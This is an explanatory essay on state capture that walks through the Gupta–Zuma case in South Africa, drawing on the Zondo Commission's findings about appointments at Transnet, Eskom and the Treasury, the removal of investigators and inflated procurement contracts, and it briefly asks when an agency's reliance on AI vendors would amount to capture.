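# State capture by private networks: the Gupta case and the question of AI vendors

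## What state capture is, and the South African case in outline

State capture occurs when a narrow group controls the making of public rules, appointments or major decisions for its own benefit. The state's offices, laws and elections stay formally in place, but the group determines the outcome on matters that interest it. Whoever gains this control is called the captor, and may be a person, a firm, a party or a looser network.

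Researchers coined the term "state capture" around 2000 to describe the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia. It reached a much wider public in South Africa from 2016, in connection with President Jacob Zuma and the Guptas, a family of businessmen close to him. A judicial inquiry into the affair produced an unusually full public record, which makes the Gupta case useful for studying how capture works.

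The Gupta case is also relevant to public agencies' growing reliance on AI vendors, companies that supply AI models or services built on them. An agency might slowly lose control of its decisions to such a company without anyone noticing. To judge whether that would be capture, we need to distinguish capture from dependence and influence. An agency is dependent on a supplier if it cannot do its work without that supplier, as every ministry depends on an electricity company that has no part in its decisions. A supplier has influence if its views affect the agency's decisions. Capture begins only when the supplier, or someone acting through it, controls the decision and uses that control for its own benefit.

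### Bending rules and making them

Administrative corruption is paying officials to bend how existing rules are applied. The simplest case is a driver who bribes a police officer to escape a fine. This example comes from *State Capture in Transition*, a statement written for the South African inquiry by Hellman and Kaufmann, two of the scholars behind the concept of state capture. The sums can be larger. In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann recalls looking for an office in newly independent Ukraine as the World Bank's first head of mission there. A senior official at the Ministry of Real Estate gave him a document to sign that would have committed him to pay tens of thousands of dollars into a private account in Vienna in exchange for premises. Kaufmann walked out and complained to the prime minister's office. The official wanted money for something his ministry provided anyway, and paying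 him would not have changed any rule.

Regulatory capture is an agency's tendency to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate, as when a bank supervisor is lenient with banks. Kaufmann cites research finding that politically influential American commercial banks were less likely to face formal enforcement action between 2000 and 2015. Capture could explain this, but these banks may also have broken fewer rules because they could afford compliance lawyers.

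Samsung is a useful example because its critics accuse it of both administrative corruption, such as paying a prosecutor to drop a case, and state capture, which involves controlling the rules themselves. The company had faced several accusations of bribing South Korean prosecutors, judges and other officials. *Varieties of state capture* (Ismail, 2025) relays the political scientist Jong-sung You's argument that when anti-corruption reforms made bribery riskier, Samsung turned towards controlling the rules on corporate governance, including tax and inheritance law, so that the Lee family could keep control of the firm across generations.

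Hellman and Kaufmann distinguish state capture, which shapes the law itself, from corruption that distorts how officials carry out the law. The size of the bribe and the rank of the official do not determine which it is. Kaufmann calls this a difference in kind, because most firms take the rules as given while a captor writes them.

### How the concept grew

Regulatory capture is the older of the two ideas. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry acquires its own regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He added that the industry gains less than the rest of the community loses. Others had already come close to this argument. The historian Gabriel Kolko described corporate influence over American regulators in 1963, and in 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained how small, organised interests get their way against large, unorganised ones.

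*Seize the state, seize the day*, a 2000 World Bank working paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, extended the idea from single regulators to the whole state. It examined the former Soviet bloc, where governments were handing out property while writing the basic rules of a market economy. A firm that bought the right clause in a privatisation law could profit from it for decades. The paper drew on a 1999 survey in which managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries reported whether private payments to people in parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or the political parties had affected their business.

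They also distinguished capture, which meant shaping the rules through private payments to officials, from influence, which meant shaping them without such payments. Later writers have often dropped this distinction. Large, established firms with formal ties to the state tended to have influence already, inherited from the old system, while newcomers who lacked it paid officials instead. Either route could produce the same favourable law.

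In this first version the captors were businesspeople. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) describes them as the future oligarchs, who bought influence over policy with kickbacks or promises of favours. Political scientists soon found this version too narrow. Anna Grzymala-Busse wrote in 2008 about governing politicians who take from the state they run, and Dávid-Barrett likewise counts rulers and parties as possible captors. The Center on International Cooperation's *State Capture and Inequality* (2021) defines the captors only as "narrow interest groups" that take control of the institutions and processes that make public policy and shut out the rest of the public. Kaufmann, whose early work looked only at captors outside the state, now also includes those within it.

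The wider concept is less precise. Ismail points out that scholars no longer clearly separate state capture from older terms such as crony capitalism, clientelism (the exchange of favours for political support) and neopatrimonialism (personal rule behind a front of formal institutions). If an elected party can capture the state that voters asked it to run, we need a way to tell capture from ordinary government that rewards its friends. That distinction has to rest on how narrow the group is and how private the benefit is, and both are matters of degree. But describing the South African case requires the wider concept, because one that allowed only businesspeople as captors would barely cover a president who uses his own constitutional powers on a family's behalf.

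### Capture within the law

State capture can be lawful, even though most people think of corruption as law-breaking. Kaufmann argues that a captor who shapes the law can make it permit what the captor means to do. Suppose a company gets a procurement act amended so that contracts in its field no longer need a tender. Every contract it then receives without competition is legal, and a prosecutor who examines them one by one will find no offence. Hellman and Kaufmann include lobbying, campaign finance and the regulation of banks among the areas where capture can be lawful. On their account, the elite in power decides what is legal, so legality cannot serve as an independent check on that elite.

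Bribery figures can therefore make a rich country with sophisticated institutions look cleaner than it is, because undue influence there may never involve a bribe. The argument also moves the boundary drawn in the 2000 paper, so that lobbying without payment, which the paper classed as influence, may count as capture. Kaufmann replaces legality as the test with benefit to the few at the expense of society, a standard that invites dispute about almost any tariff or subsidy. Lawful capture is possible, but it is harder to prove than unlawful capture because the accuser has to show who controlled the rule as well as who gained from it.

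### The people and institutions in the South African case

Jacob Zuma replaced Thabo Mbeki as leader of the African National Congress (ANC), the party in power since the end of apartheid, in December 2007, and became president of the country in 2009. The Gupta brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh, had come from India in the 1990s and built up interests in computers, mining and the media. Holden (2023), in *State capture was only the first step*, notes that they gave Zuma's son Duduzane a job when others were keeping well away from the Zumas. Salim Essa, a businessman, was among their closest associates. The inquiry used the term "Gupta enterprise" for the family, their associates and the companies they controlled.

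The public bodies that matter most are Transnet, the state-owned freight rail and ports company, and Eskom, the state-owned power utility. Together they paid out more than 97 per cent of what the inquiry counted as tainted spending, meaning all public money paid under contracts in which it found the Gupta enterprise involved. The South African Revenue Service (SARS), which collects taxes, also matters because a well-run revenue service can detect money that has no honest explanation.

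The Public Protector is a constitutional office that investigates complaints of misconduct in government. Thuli Madonsela, who held the office from 2009 to 2016, investigated claims that the Guptas had influenced the choice of ministers, company directors and contractors. Her report, *State of Capture*, found the allegations serious and widespread, but her office lacked the time and money to investigate them fully. The report therefore called for a judicial inquiry led by a judge whom the Chief Justice, rather than Zuma, would select.

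| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | Zuma becomes president. |
| 2011 | Allegations about the Gupta brothers' influence come up in Parliament. |
| April 2013 | A plane with about 200 guests of the Gupta family lands at Waterkloof, an air force base. |
| September 2014 | Zuma appoints Tom Moyane to head SARS. |
| December 2015 | Zuma dismisses the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, for the little-known Des van Rooyen, and within days has to bring in Pravin Gordhan instead. |
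| November 2016 | The Public Protector's *State of Capture* becomes public. |
| March 2017 | Zuma dismisses Gordhan and the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas. |
| Mid-2017 | Journalists begin to publish the "Gupta leaks", a large cache of emails. |
| December 2017 | Cyril Ramaphosa wins the leadership of the ANC. |
| January 2018 | Zuma appoints the judicial inquiry, after the High Court rules that the Public Protector's direction binds him. |
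| February 2018 | Zuma resigns and Ramaphosa becomes president. |
| August 2018 | The inquiry's public hearings begin. |
| January to June 2022 | The inquiry hands over its report in stages. |
| October 2022 | Ramaphosa sends Parliament his response. |

### The Commission and its definition

Deputy Chief Justice Raymond Zondo chaired the inquiry, usually called the Zondo Commission. Its terms of reference covered "allegations of state capture, corruption and fraud" anywhere in the public sector. Zondo remarked that following them literally would have meant investigating every municipality and department in the country and taken more than ten years. The Commission concentrated on irregular appointments, the conduct of the national executive, and the Gupta enterprise's hold on state companies and agencies. It could search premises and compel people to testify or hand over documents. The South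 African government's *State Capture Commission of Inquiry frequently asked questions* states that the Commission could not prosecute and that its recommendations do not bind the government. More than 300 witnesses testified over 429 days, and the documentary record runs to 1.7 million pages.

Neither the terms of reference nor South African law defined state capture, so the Commission wrote its own definition in Part VI, Volume 2 of its report. *The Zondo Commission* (2022), a summary by the Public Affairs Research Institute (PARI) in Johannesburg, reproduces the text. The Commission described capture in South Africa as a project in which "a relatively small group of actors", with collaborators inside and outside the state, conspired to redirect public resources to themselves, "criminally and in defiance of the Constitution". They exploited or weakened key institutions, including law enforcement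 and the intelligence services. They did much of this through "strategic appointments and dismissals" and by reorganising procurement. They also undermined oversight and manipulated the public narrative. Besides money, the group wanted to secure future power and gain control of the political order, or significant parts of it, by means that were "necessarily opaque and intrinsically unconstitutional".

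The Commission then split this definition into nine elements and found all nine present. Seven restate the definition. The other two add people it leaves out: powerful politicians, some in the ruling party, who supported the project or let it happen, and private professionals such as auditors, lawyers and consultants, who helped disguise it.

The Commission's definition is narrower than the academic ones in one respect and broader in another. It is narrower because it makes crime and breach of the constitution part of the concept, and so would exclude the lawful capture that worries Kaufmann. That is understandable in a judicial body describing one case, but it makes the definition a poor template for countries where the captors have changed the law first. It is broader because it covers the Gupta enterprise, which made its money mainly from contracts, whereas Hellman and his co-writers were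 thinking chiefly of legislation and policy. Someone who rigs a tender distorts the application of a rule, which on a strict reading is administrative corruption, however large the tender.

The South African case counts as state capture because the network gained control over appointments and rules at state companies, not just over individual contracts. PARI describes how, at one state company after another, members of the network moved into strategic posts, changed the governance rules to concentrate power in their own hands, and sidelined employees who objected. A group that chooses the officials and rewrites the procedures doesn't need to bribe someone for each new contract, as an ordinary corrupt supplier would.

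### Fast or gradual, open or covert

Cases of capture differ in how long the captor took to gain control and in whether outsiders could see, at the time, who held control and for whose benefit. Four cases that Ismail discusses show the possible combinations. She sorts countries differently, by the strength of their institutions and their level of democracy, and the placing here is a matter of judgement.

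State capture in Sri Lanka under Gotabaya Rajapaksa was fast, and the public knew his family was in charge. After winning the presidency in 2019, Rajapaksa made one brother prime minister and finance minister, later gave the finance post to a second brother, and made a third irrigation minister. The government cut taxes, which allegedly benefited businesses close to the family, and tax revenue fell from 11.6 to 8.1 per cent of national income within a year. It also abolished the commissions that oversaw procurement and audit. By 2022 the country had run out of foreign exchange, and protesters drove the president abroad.

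From 2010 onwards, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary gradually reduced the independence of the courts and the media, largely through laws that parliament passed in public. Ismail suspects it did so partly to escape accountability for corruption.

In Malaysia, state capture was fast and covert. In 2009, the year he took office, Prime Minister Najib Razak set up 1MDB, a state development company whose loans the government guaranteed. Najib was also finance minister, so he and a few allies controlled the company almost from the start. They got it exempted from the money-laundering controls that applied to the country's other sovereign wealth funds, and about $3.5 billion reached Najib. The public learned of it in 2015, when a former employee of a 1MDB business partner leaked emails. The government then classified the auditor general's report as an official secret.

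Most accounts classify state capture in South Africa as gradual and covert. The "gradual" label is easy to defend. In *Betrayal of the Promise*, an influential report by academics from four universities, Bhorat, Buthelezi and colleagues (2017) called the process a "silent coup" and tied it to four public moments over almost five years: the police killing of striking miners at Marikana in August 2012, the Waterkloof landing, the attempt to bribe Mcebisi Jonas in late 2015, and the cabinet reshuffle of March 2017. The summary on the New South Institute's page for the report (2017) dates the same coup to 2015, and this inconsistency is further evidence that the process was not sudden.

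The word "covert" is more open to challenge. Ismail argues that capture in a country with working institutions is hard to conceal, because the captors have to appoint agency heads, amend regulations, hire consulting firms and seek approvals through formal channels, and each step leaves a record. She contrasts this with the gold-mining area of Kamituga in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where four separate networks share the proceeds of informal taxes. People there can see who collects the money, but mostly not who distributes it. The South African case looks much more open by comparison, since Members of Parliament were hearing allegations about the Guptas in 2011 and the Waterkloof landing caused public outrage two years later.

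State capture in South Africa was open in some respects and covert in others. The acts were public, since any newspaper could report that a state company had a new chief executive, but who had picked the executive and what the executive was expected to do in return stayed hidden. Bhorat and colleagues describe networks whose members took care to hide, deny or "consciously 'not know'" whatever contradicted their official roles, and add that some officials took part without understanding what they were contributing to. For the purpose of detection, the South African case was therefore covert, because a person could have followed every step in the press and still not have known that there was a captor.

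### Who captured whom

*Betrayal of the Promise*, whose writers included Ivor Chipkin and Mark Swilling, set out to replace the popular account in which a rich family bought a president. That account fits both the original theory of capture, in which businesspeople capture politicians, and the complaints that set off the Public Protector's investigation. The report objects that the image of a criminal network seizing the state hides "the existence of a political project".

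On this reading, South Africa had two states at once. The constitutional state consisted of the formal rules about what government may do. The shadow state consisted of secretive relationships among politicians, officials, state-company managers, security services and private brokers. The group used each state to get what it could not get through the other. Zuma, the patron, stood at the top with direct access to public resources. An elite below him handed out the patronage, and brokers managed it. The Guptas were brokers, though with the Zuma family they formed the most powerful node in the network.

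The purpose also went beyond theft. Bhorat and colleagues describe the "repurposing" of institutions to fund the group, keep its political coalition together and protect it from the law. The project was justified as "radical economic transformation", an ANC policy of shifting economic ownership to the black majority. Bhorat and colleagues thought such a transformation necessary but objected to its use as cover. They also took seriously a motive that the popular version leaves out. Some participants believed that the formal rules were rigged in favour of white-owned business, and so felt entitled to break them.

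This account has weak points. It was based largely on public information, before the leaked emails had been studied and before the Commission had heard any witnesses. An intention to build a new political order is also much harder to document than a payment. The report also concedes that the elite did not necessarily have a strong strategic centre and that some of its members competed with one another, which fits poorly with the word "coup".

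The Commission's evidence supports the claim that state capture in South Africa extended beyond the Guptas. PARI reads it as showing several networks around Zuma, of which the Gupta enterprise was one. Others operated around Bosasa, a private contractor to the state, around the passenger rail agency PRASA, and in the Free State province, sometimes with no link to each other except Zuma himself. The chairman wrote in the Zondo Commission's *State Capture Established* that there was substantial evidence that the ANC had also benefited, through payments from third parties who had allegedly won government contracts corruptly. The ANC's majority in Parliament also gave it effective control over the body meant to oversee the executive.

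The disagreement over who captured the state is partly about definitions. People who count only private actors as captors name the Guptas, while those who also count politicians add Zuma and perhaps a faction of his party. The rest of the disagreement is about cause, which matters in practice because the family's departure would have ended the problem if it alone had corrupted an otherwise sound state. PARI concludes that other networks also used the conditions that let the Gupta enterprise operate.

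## Placing allies in office and removing those who resist

A captor who controls appointments does not need to bribe officials for each contract, because one appointee can decide many later matters. A chief executive picks the senior managers, decides which proposals reach the board, and can sign or refuse to sign contracts for years. Managers who owe him their jobs may do what he wants without knowing who asked him for it.

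Appointments also attract little legal scrutiny. South Africa's constitution lets the president appoint cabinet ministers and dismiss them without proving wrongdoing. At Transnet, the minister of public enterprises chooses the directors, the chief executive and the finance chief. Corruption Watch's *Reform of SOE procurement boards should exclude ministers says Zondo* (2022) quotes a warning that this power could produce a chief executive "whose loyalties are to the minister rather than the organisation". But ministers prefer to work with people they trust, so an appointee's loyalty is weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be that outsiders knew of an appointment before it was announced, or that the official reason for a dismissal was false.

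### Transnet, from the minister down

The Commission found that the attempt to capture Transnet began in 2009, when the company needed a new chief executive. The board wanted Sipho Maseko. Zuma insisted on Siyabonga Gama, who ran the freight rail division, although he had been judged unsuitable in the selection process, according to TimesLIVE's *Zondo report unveils a hornets’ nest of corruption and racketeering* (2022). Barbara Hogan, the minister of public enterprises, would not appoint Gama, and Transnet had no permanent chief executive for about two years. In 2010 the company dismissed Gama for misconduct, which included favouring a firm that belonged to Siphiwe Nyanda, a cabinet minister and vocal supporter of Gama.

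Zuma removed Hogan in a reshuffle late that year and gave her post to Malusi Gigaba. By December Transnet had a new board. Corruption Watch's *Zondo final report* (2022) recounts that Gigaba almost immediately told the board to look into Gama's dismissal and take advice on how to reinstate him. The new chairman, Mafika Mkwanazi, misled his fellow directors about the strength of the case against Gama, Corruption Watch reports, and Gama got his old job back in 2011. The Commission concluded by inference that someone had settled the outcome in advance and that there was a "high probability" that Zuma had given the instruction. It left law enforcement agencies to investigate whether Zuma and Gigaba had unduly influenced the board.

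The new directors included Iqbal Sharma, who had several business interests in common with Salim Essa, the Guptas' associate. Both men held shares in Elgasolve, which owned most of VR Laser Services, a contractor to Transnet. Sharma declared his Elgasolve directorship only in 2013, according to Bizcommunity.

Brian Molefe became chief executive of Transnet in February 2011. On paper he was a strong candidate, since he had run the Public Investment Corporation, which invests the pension money of state employees. But *The New Age*, a newspaper the Guptas owned, had named him as the next chief executive in December 2010, before the appointment was announced. Anoj Singh, who became the permanent finance chief in 2012, held the other key executive post. A finance chief supplies the figures that make a purchase look affordable, and can explain to directors why the price has gone up.

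In 2011 the board also set up an acquisitions and disposals committee, chaired by Sharma. Until then, directors had had no say in procurement. Many companies have such a committee so that people outside management can examine the largest purchases. At Transnet, a big proposal would now go from Molefe, with Singh's figures attached, to Sharma's committee and then to the full board. The Commission found that Molefe, Singh and Sharma were all allies of the Gupta enterprise, although the organisation chart alone would have suggested that oversight had improved since 2010.

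Zuma could not get Gama into a senior post while Hogan was minister, and Gigaba could not reinstate him without a board willing to reopen the case. Once the minister and the board had changed, the president did not need to intervene in the remaining appointments. When Molefe left for Eskom in 2015, Gama took over as chief executive, and the Commission considered that his promotion had secured the continued capture of Transnet.

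Gigaba denied that he had served the Guptas, and Zuma disputed the evidence about his part in Gama's career. The Commission rejected both accounts, finding that Zuma had lied about Gama and, as Daily Maverick's *Guptas ran a racketeering enterprise, says Zondo* (2022) reports, that nobody should believe Gigaba's testimony. An inquiry's findings carry less weight than a criminal conviction. The case against Gigaba also rests on a pattern. Each of his appointments has an innocent explanation, but it is hard to find a single one that covers Gama's return, Sharma's seat and the newspaper's advance knowledge of Molefe's appointment.

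### The same two posts at Eskom

In March 2015, while the country was suffering power cuts, Eskom's board suspended the chief executive, Tshediso Matona, the finance director, Tsholofelo Molefe, and two other executives. The directors said they wanted an inquiry into the company and that the executives should stay away while it ran. Brian Molefe arrived from Transnet the following month, and Singh joined him as finance chief later in the year.

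Zola Tsotsi, Eskom's chairman at the time, traced the plan to a meeting with Zuma at the president's residence in Durban. Dudu Myeni, a close ally of Zuma who chaired South African Airways (SAA), also attended. Two Eskom employees, Suzanne Daniels and Abram Masango, testified that Essa had told them about the suspensions the day before the board voted. Both said that Matshela Koko had brought them to meet Essa. Koko, who was one of the four suspended executives and the only one who later returned to work, denied their account.

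The Commission accepted that the Guptas and Essa were behind the suspensions. If Daniels and Masango told the truth, a businessman with no position at Eskom knew its directors' decision before they made it, and the official reason for the suspensions is very hard to believe. The Commission also held Zuma responsible. Daily Maverick (2022) describes his role at Eskom and the National Treasury as "unequivocally central".

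### The finance ministry

Fikile Mbalula, whom Zuma made sports minister in 2010, told the Commission that Ajay Gupta had congratulated him before the president announced the appointment. He had raised the matter inside the ANC in 2011. His account shows that the family had access to the president, but not that it chose the minister, since a friend of Zuma's might have heard the news early.

Mcebisi Jonas's account is harder to explain that way. Jonas, then deputy finance minister, went to the Gupta family's house in Johannesburg on 23 October 2015. He testified that Rajesh Gupta, known as Tony, offered to make him finance minister if he would work with the family and remove senior Treasury officials who stood in its way. According to Jonas, the offer came with R600 million, including R600,000 available immediately in cash. Jonas refused. Duduzane Zuma and Fana Hlongwane, a businessman, were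 also at the house, and both denied that anyone had offered a bribe. The Commission believed Jonas and recommended that prosecutors consider charging Rajesh Gupta, as Polity (2022) reports.

Nhlanhla Nene was still finance minister at the time of that meeting, and Zuma dismissed him less than seven weeks later. This supports Jonas's account, because a family that had only heard gossip about the coming dismissal could not have offered Jonas the job.

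Zuma said that Nene had done satisfactory work and was dismissed because the ANC's leaders wanted him for a job at the new BRICS bank, a development bank set up by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Commission found this nonsensical. No such job had been advertised, and Zuma had no authority to offer it on the bank's behalf, the Mail & Guardian reports.

The Commission found that Nene was really removed because he had refused to approve certain transactions. BusinessLIVE's *State Capture report* (2022) lists four that he or Pravin Gordhan resisted. One was a plan to buy nuclear power stations, which Zuma discussed with selected ministers on 8 December 2015, the day before he dismissed Nene. The second and third were SAA's deal for Airbus aircraft and its proposed route to Khartoum. The fourth was Denel Asia, a venture between the state arms company Denel and a firm linked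 to the Guptas. The State Capture Commission's *The Attempted Capture of the National Treasury* acknowledges that some transactions may have been objectionable only because of particular terms. Nene was dismissed for examining those terms, which was the Treasury's job.

The Public Protector's investigators used phone records to place Nene's replacement, Des van Rooyen, near the Gupta house at least seven times, including the day before his appointment. He held the post for four days before the currency's collapse and pressure from bankers and senior ANC figures made Zuma bring back Gordhan.

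Zuma dismissed Gordhan and Jonas in March 2017, citing an intelligence report that accused them of plotting with foreign interests against the government. The report was fake, and the Commission concluded that Zuma had used it as a pretext so that the attempt to capture the Treasury could continue, according to Moonstone's *Fake intelligence report used to fire Gordhan and Jonas*. Gigaba, the minister who had changed Transnet's board, became finance minister.

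Zuma has denied being under the Guptas' control. In July 2019 he told the Commission that they were his friends, that he had done nothing unlawful with them, and that foreign and apartheid-era intelligence agencies had been conspiring against him for decades. He later refused to return, so he never answered questions about much of the detailed evidence.

The Commission concluded that Zuma "would do anything that the Guptas wanted him to do". This fits the Jonas offer and Nene's dismissal, but makes Zuma sound more passive than some of the evidence suggests. He was pressing for Gama in 2009, before most of the Gupta enterprise's business with Transnet, and the nuclear plan was a presidential project even though the Guptas and his son Duduzane had a stake in a uranium mine. The appointments fit at least as well with the view of Bhorat and colleagues that Zuma was a patron who used the family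 for his own purposes as well as serving theirs.

### Removing the investigators

The offices that could have investigated the network were also at risk. The president could not dismiss the head of the National Prosecuting Authority at will, as he could a cabinet minister. By law, the holder serves a fixed term and can lose office only on specified grounds, such as misconduct or incapacity, after a formal process that involves Parliament.

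Zuma appointed Mxolisi Nxasana as head of the National Prosecuting Authority in 2013. The following year he moved towards an inquiry into whether Nxasana was fit for the job, citing matters such as old criminal convictions. The inquiry never reached a finding. In May 2015, less than two years into a ten-year term, Nxasana left with a settlement of R17.3 million. Zuma maintained Nxasana had asked to go. Nxasana said he had wanted to stay, and that Zuma had feared he would revive old corruption charges against the president.

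The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that Zuma had in effect bought Nxasana out of office. It declared the settlement invalid, ordered Nxasana to repay the money and set aside the appointment of his successor, Shaun Abrahams. By then Abrahams had been in office for three years. In October 2016 he had announced fraud charges against Gordhan, who was resisting the Guptas at the Treasury, but dropped them within weeks for lack of a case. Abrahams denied any political motive.

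If Nxasana was right, his removal was mainly about Zuma's own legal troubles and had little to do with the Guptas. It would still have helped them, since a prosecution service reluctant to pursue the president would also be reluctant to pursue his friends. The court could intervene because the law set conditions for removing a chief prosecutor, but nobody could have asked it to reinstate Nene on similar grounds.

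The critical events in the intelligence service came earlier. In 2009 Zuma merged the domestic and foreign services into a single State Security Agency by a proclamation that the Commission found unconstitutional. In 2011 three of the agency's most senior officials, Jeff Maqetuka, Gibson Njenje and Mo Shaik, wanted to investigate the Gupta family, partly because of Mbalula's story. Njenje and Shaik testified that their minister, Siyabonga Cwele, had opposed the investigation. All three officials had left by early 2012.

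The Commission found that Zuma had halted the investigation. Daily Maverick's *Investigate Arthur Fraser, David Mahlobo and Thulani Dlomo* reports that the Commission also suggested a commission might not have been needed if the agency had acted "when the symptoms first appeared". This may be optimistic, because the agency's warning would have gone to the president whose friends were under investigation. Even so, an official file on the Guptas in 2011 would have made it much harder for ministers to say later that they had not known.

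Tom Moyane, whom Zuma chose to lead the revenue service, forced out experienced staff and broke up the units that enforced compliance. A network trying to capture a state needs less control over investigating bodies than over state companies. At Transnet, the Gupta network needed people who would approve purchases, but at the prosecution service or the intelligence agency it only needed staff not to investigate.

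### The ruling party's deployment committee

Zuma and his ministers made these appointments in a system that already encouraged the ANC to choose officials. Since the late 1990s the party has had a policy of "cadre deployment", placing its members, or people it trusts, in important public positions. A deployment committee, chaired by the party's deputy president, considers candidates and tells the ministers who formally make the appointments which ones it prefers. The committee's remit extends well beyond the cabinet to senior civil servants and the boards of state companies. Cyril Ramaphosa chaired it for most of the years the Commission examined.

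Ramaphosa defended deployment when he testified in 2021. He argued that a party that wins an election is entitled to put people in place who will carry out its programme, as parties do in many democracies. He said the committee only made recommendations, and candidates still had to go through the normal selection process and meet the requirements of the job. He conceded that some deployments had gone wrong, but blamed how people had used the policy rather than the policy itself.

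Appointing political allies can be legitimate. An incoming American president fills about 4,000 federal posts, and few people would call that state capture. The ANC also had a specific reason to intervene in appointments after apartheid, because it inherited a civil service that had administered white minority rule. A party committee that openly proposes a competent candidate does less harm than a private family that secretly chooses one.

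The Commission rejected the defence on both law and fact. The constitution forbids favouring or prejudicing public servants only because they support a particular party, and public service law requires appointments on grounds such as training, skills and competence. The Commission therefore considered it unlawful for a president, minister or official to take the committee's recommendations into account when appointing them. It also doubted that they were only recommendations. A minister who belongs to the ANC, and whose career depends on its leaders, will find it hard to ignore their preferred candidate. Hogan had told the Commission that the party treated the choice of executives at state companies as its own.

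The Commission's legal conclusion did not bind the courts, and they have not fully shared it. In 2024 the High Court in Pretoria dismissed an application by the Democratic Alliance, the largest opposition party during the Commission's work, to have the deployment policy declared unconstitutional.

It is also unclear how much the committee contributed to the capture. The ANC could not produce minutes of the committee's meetings from the years when Ramaphosa chaired it, so the Zondo Commission could not reliably trace which appointments had come before it. The Commission blamed the party more broadly for "deploying persons to the highest positions in the state" and for letting capture happen. The Gupta enterprise did not need the committee to choose its candidates, because it benefited from a political culture in which a minister's appointment of a party favourite seemed normal and an official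 who owed a job to the party had reason not to ask who else had wanted the appointment.

### Why the Treasury held out

The attempt to capture the National Treasury lasted from about 2012 to 2017 and mostly failed. Daily Maverick's *‘Almost a miracle’ Treasury wasn’t captured, says Chief Justice* reports that Zondo called it "almost a miracle" that the Guptas did not take control there, and that he shuddered to think what would have happened if Zuma had not been forced to move Van Rooyen and his advisers.

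The Treasury's resistance came from both its ministers and its officials. Gordhan and Nene took the same position in turn, so replacing one with the other changed nothing. Long-serving officials below them knew the transactions and had written down their objections. Lungisa Fuzile, the department's most senior civil servant, told the Commission about the pressure they faced, including attempts to move the budget to the president's office. That move would have given Zuma control of public spending without a cooperative finance minister.

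Both ministers testified that some of their cabinet colleagues became hostile to them after they resisted. The Commission thought that some of these colleagues might have sided with Zuma because the Treasury had also turned down their own departments' requests for money or project approval. Colleagues who have no part in a corrupt transaction can therefore isolate a minister who objects to it.

Financial markets made the greatest difference in December 2015. When Nene lost his job, the rand fell sharply and bank shares lost much of their value within two days. Bankers told the government what would follow if Van Rooyen stayed. There was no such reaction when Gigaba replaced the Transnet board, because few investors had reason to sell rand over who sat on a procurement committee. The method worked best where an appointment had large consequences that outsiders could not see.

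Even at the Treasury, the outcome was uncertain to the end. Zuma eventually removed Gordhan and Gigaba took over the ministry. Fuzile left within weeks of Gigaba's arrival. But the Gupta leaks began to appear that same winter, and Zuma's faction lost control of the ANC in December 2017. Gigaba had just under a year to change the Treasury, compared with more than three years at Transnet.

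## Turning public contracts into private income

Control over appointments gave the Gupta enterprise allies in public bodies, but it still needed a way to get money out of them. Its method changed within a few years. Its early schemes in the Free State, a largely rural province, sent public money to companies that did little of the work. Later, at Transnet, manufacturers actually delivered locomotives and paid the enterprise a share of the price.

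### Nulane and the Estina dairy

In 2011 the Free State's department of agriculture paid Nulane Investments about R25 million for a study of possible farming projects. Nulane belonged to Iqbal Sharma, who by then sat on Transnet's board. The company had no staff to carry out the study, so it paid the accounting firm Deloitte about R1.5 million to do it, leaving roughly 94 per cent of the fee. Prosecutors later alleged that most of that went to a Gupta company, but the first criminal trial over the payments ended in 2023 without a conviction.

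A larger project followed, a dairy near the town of Vrede that was supposed to give local black farmers a stake in a modern business. The province chose Estina, a company with no farming experience, to run the dairy and paid it about R280 million. Estina moved about R229 million of that, or 82 per cent, to two Gupta companies. Not all of this was necessarily profit, since the two companies may have spent some of it on the dairy. The farmers got almost nothing. Journalists later traced about R30 million to the Gupta family wedding whose guests had landed at Waterkloof.

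A provincial farm budget limited how much the enterprise could make this way, and anyone who visited Vrede could see that little of the dairy existed. Kickbacks are harder to spot. In a kickback, the supplier secretly pays a share of the contract's value to whoever secured the contract. The customer still receives the goods it ordered, so an outsider has to know what the goods should have cost to find the theft.

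### How Transnet bought its locomotives

Transnet ordered 1,259 locomotives in three purchases of 95, 100 and 1,064. China South Rail, a state-owned manufacturer, won the first two. It shared the third with China North Rail, Bombardier and General Electric. The two Chinese companies later merged.

Transnet's executives had already made it easier to steer such purchases. According to Creamer Media's *Zondo final report internal processes intentionally weakened to enable capture at Transnet* (2022), the Commission found that Molefe and Singh deliberately oversaw a major change in the rules on who could approve what, to keep certain powers for themselves. Engineering News' *State capture inquiry wants former Transnet execs to be prosecuted for graft* reports that the Commission also described changes to the criteria for judging bids that favoured "corrupt" suppliers.

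Another method was confinement, the South African term for awarding a public contract without open bidding. Confinement has legitimate uses, for example when a railway wants more of a locomotive it already runs and only one company makes it.

Francis Callard, an engineer at Transnet's freight rail division, prepared a business case for buying 100 locomotives from Mitsui, a Japanese company. He told the Commission that Transnet then changed his document unilaterally, and the contract went to China South Rail. Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission* (2021) recounts that the revised case still contained specifications taken from Mitsui's locomotives. Transnet had therefore used the features of Mitsui's locomotives to justify buying China South Rail's without a tender.

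Engineering News' *Documents 'deliberately' altered to award locomotive contract to China South Rail* reports that the contract cost R509 million more as a result. Daily Investor's figures imply a somewhat larger increase, from R3.871 billion to R4.480 billion. Gama, who ran the freight division at the time, objected that the investigators' reports had missed the nuances of the process and that the Commission should not simply adopt their conclusions. A complicated process might explain a muddled document, but it is a weaker explanation for why the muddle favoured a supplier that also paid kickbacks to Salim Essa's companies.

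### The price of the 1,064

The third purchase was much larger. By April 2013 Transnet expected it to cost R38.6 billion. The company signed the contracts in March 2014, with R7.37 billion to pay up front. China South Rail was to build 359 electric locomotives, Bombardier 240 electric locomotives, General Electric 233 diesels and China North Rail 232 diesels. In May 2014 Transnet's board approved a new cost of R54.5 billion, 41 per cent more than the April 2013 figure.

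Transnet's management attributed the increase partly to hedging, which protects a buyer against changes in the exchange rate, and to escalation, the expected rise in prices over the years of delivery. Callard and several other witnesses testified that the R38.6 billion had included both from the beginning. Daily Maverick reports that correspondence from McKinsey, the American consulting firm advising Transnet on the deal, supported their account. If the witnesses were right, Transnet counted the same costs twice.

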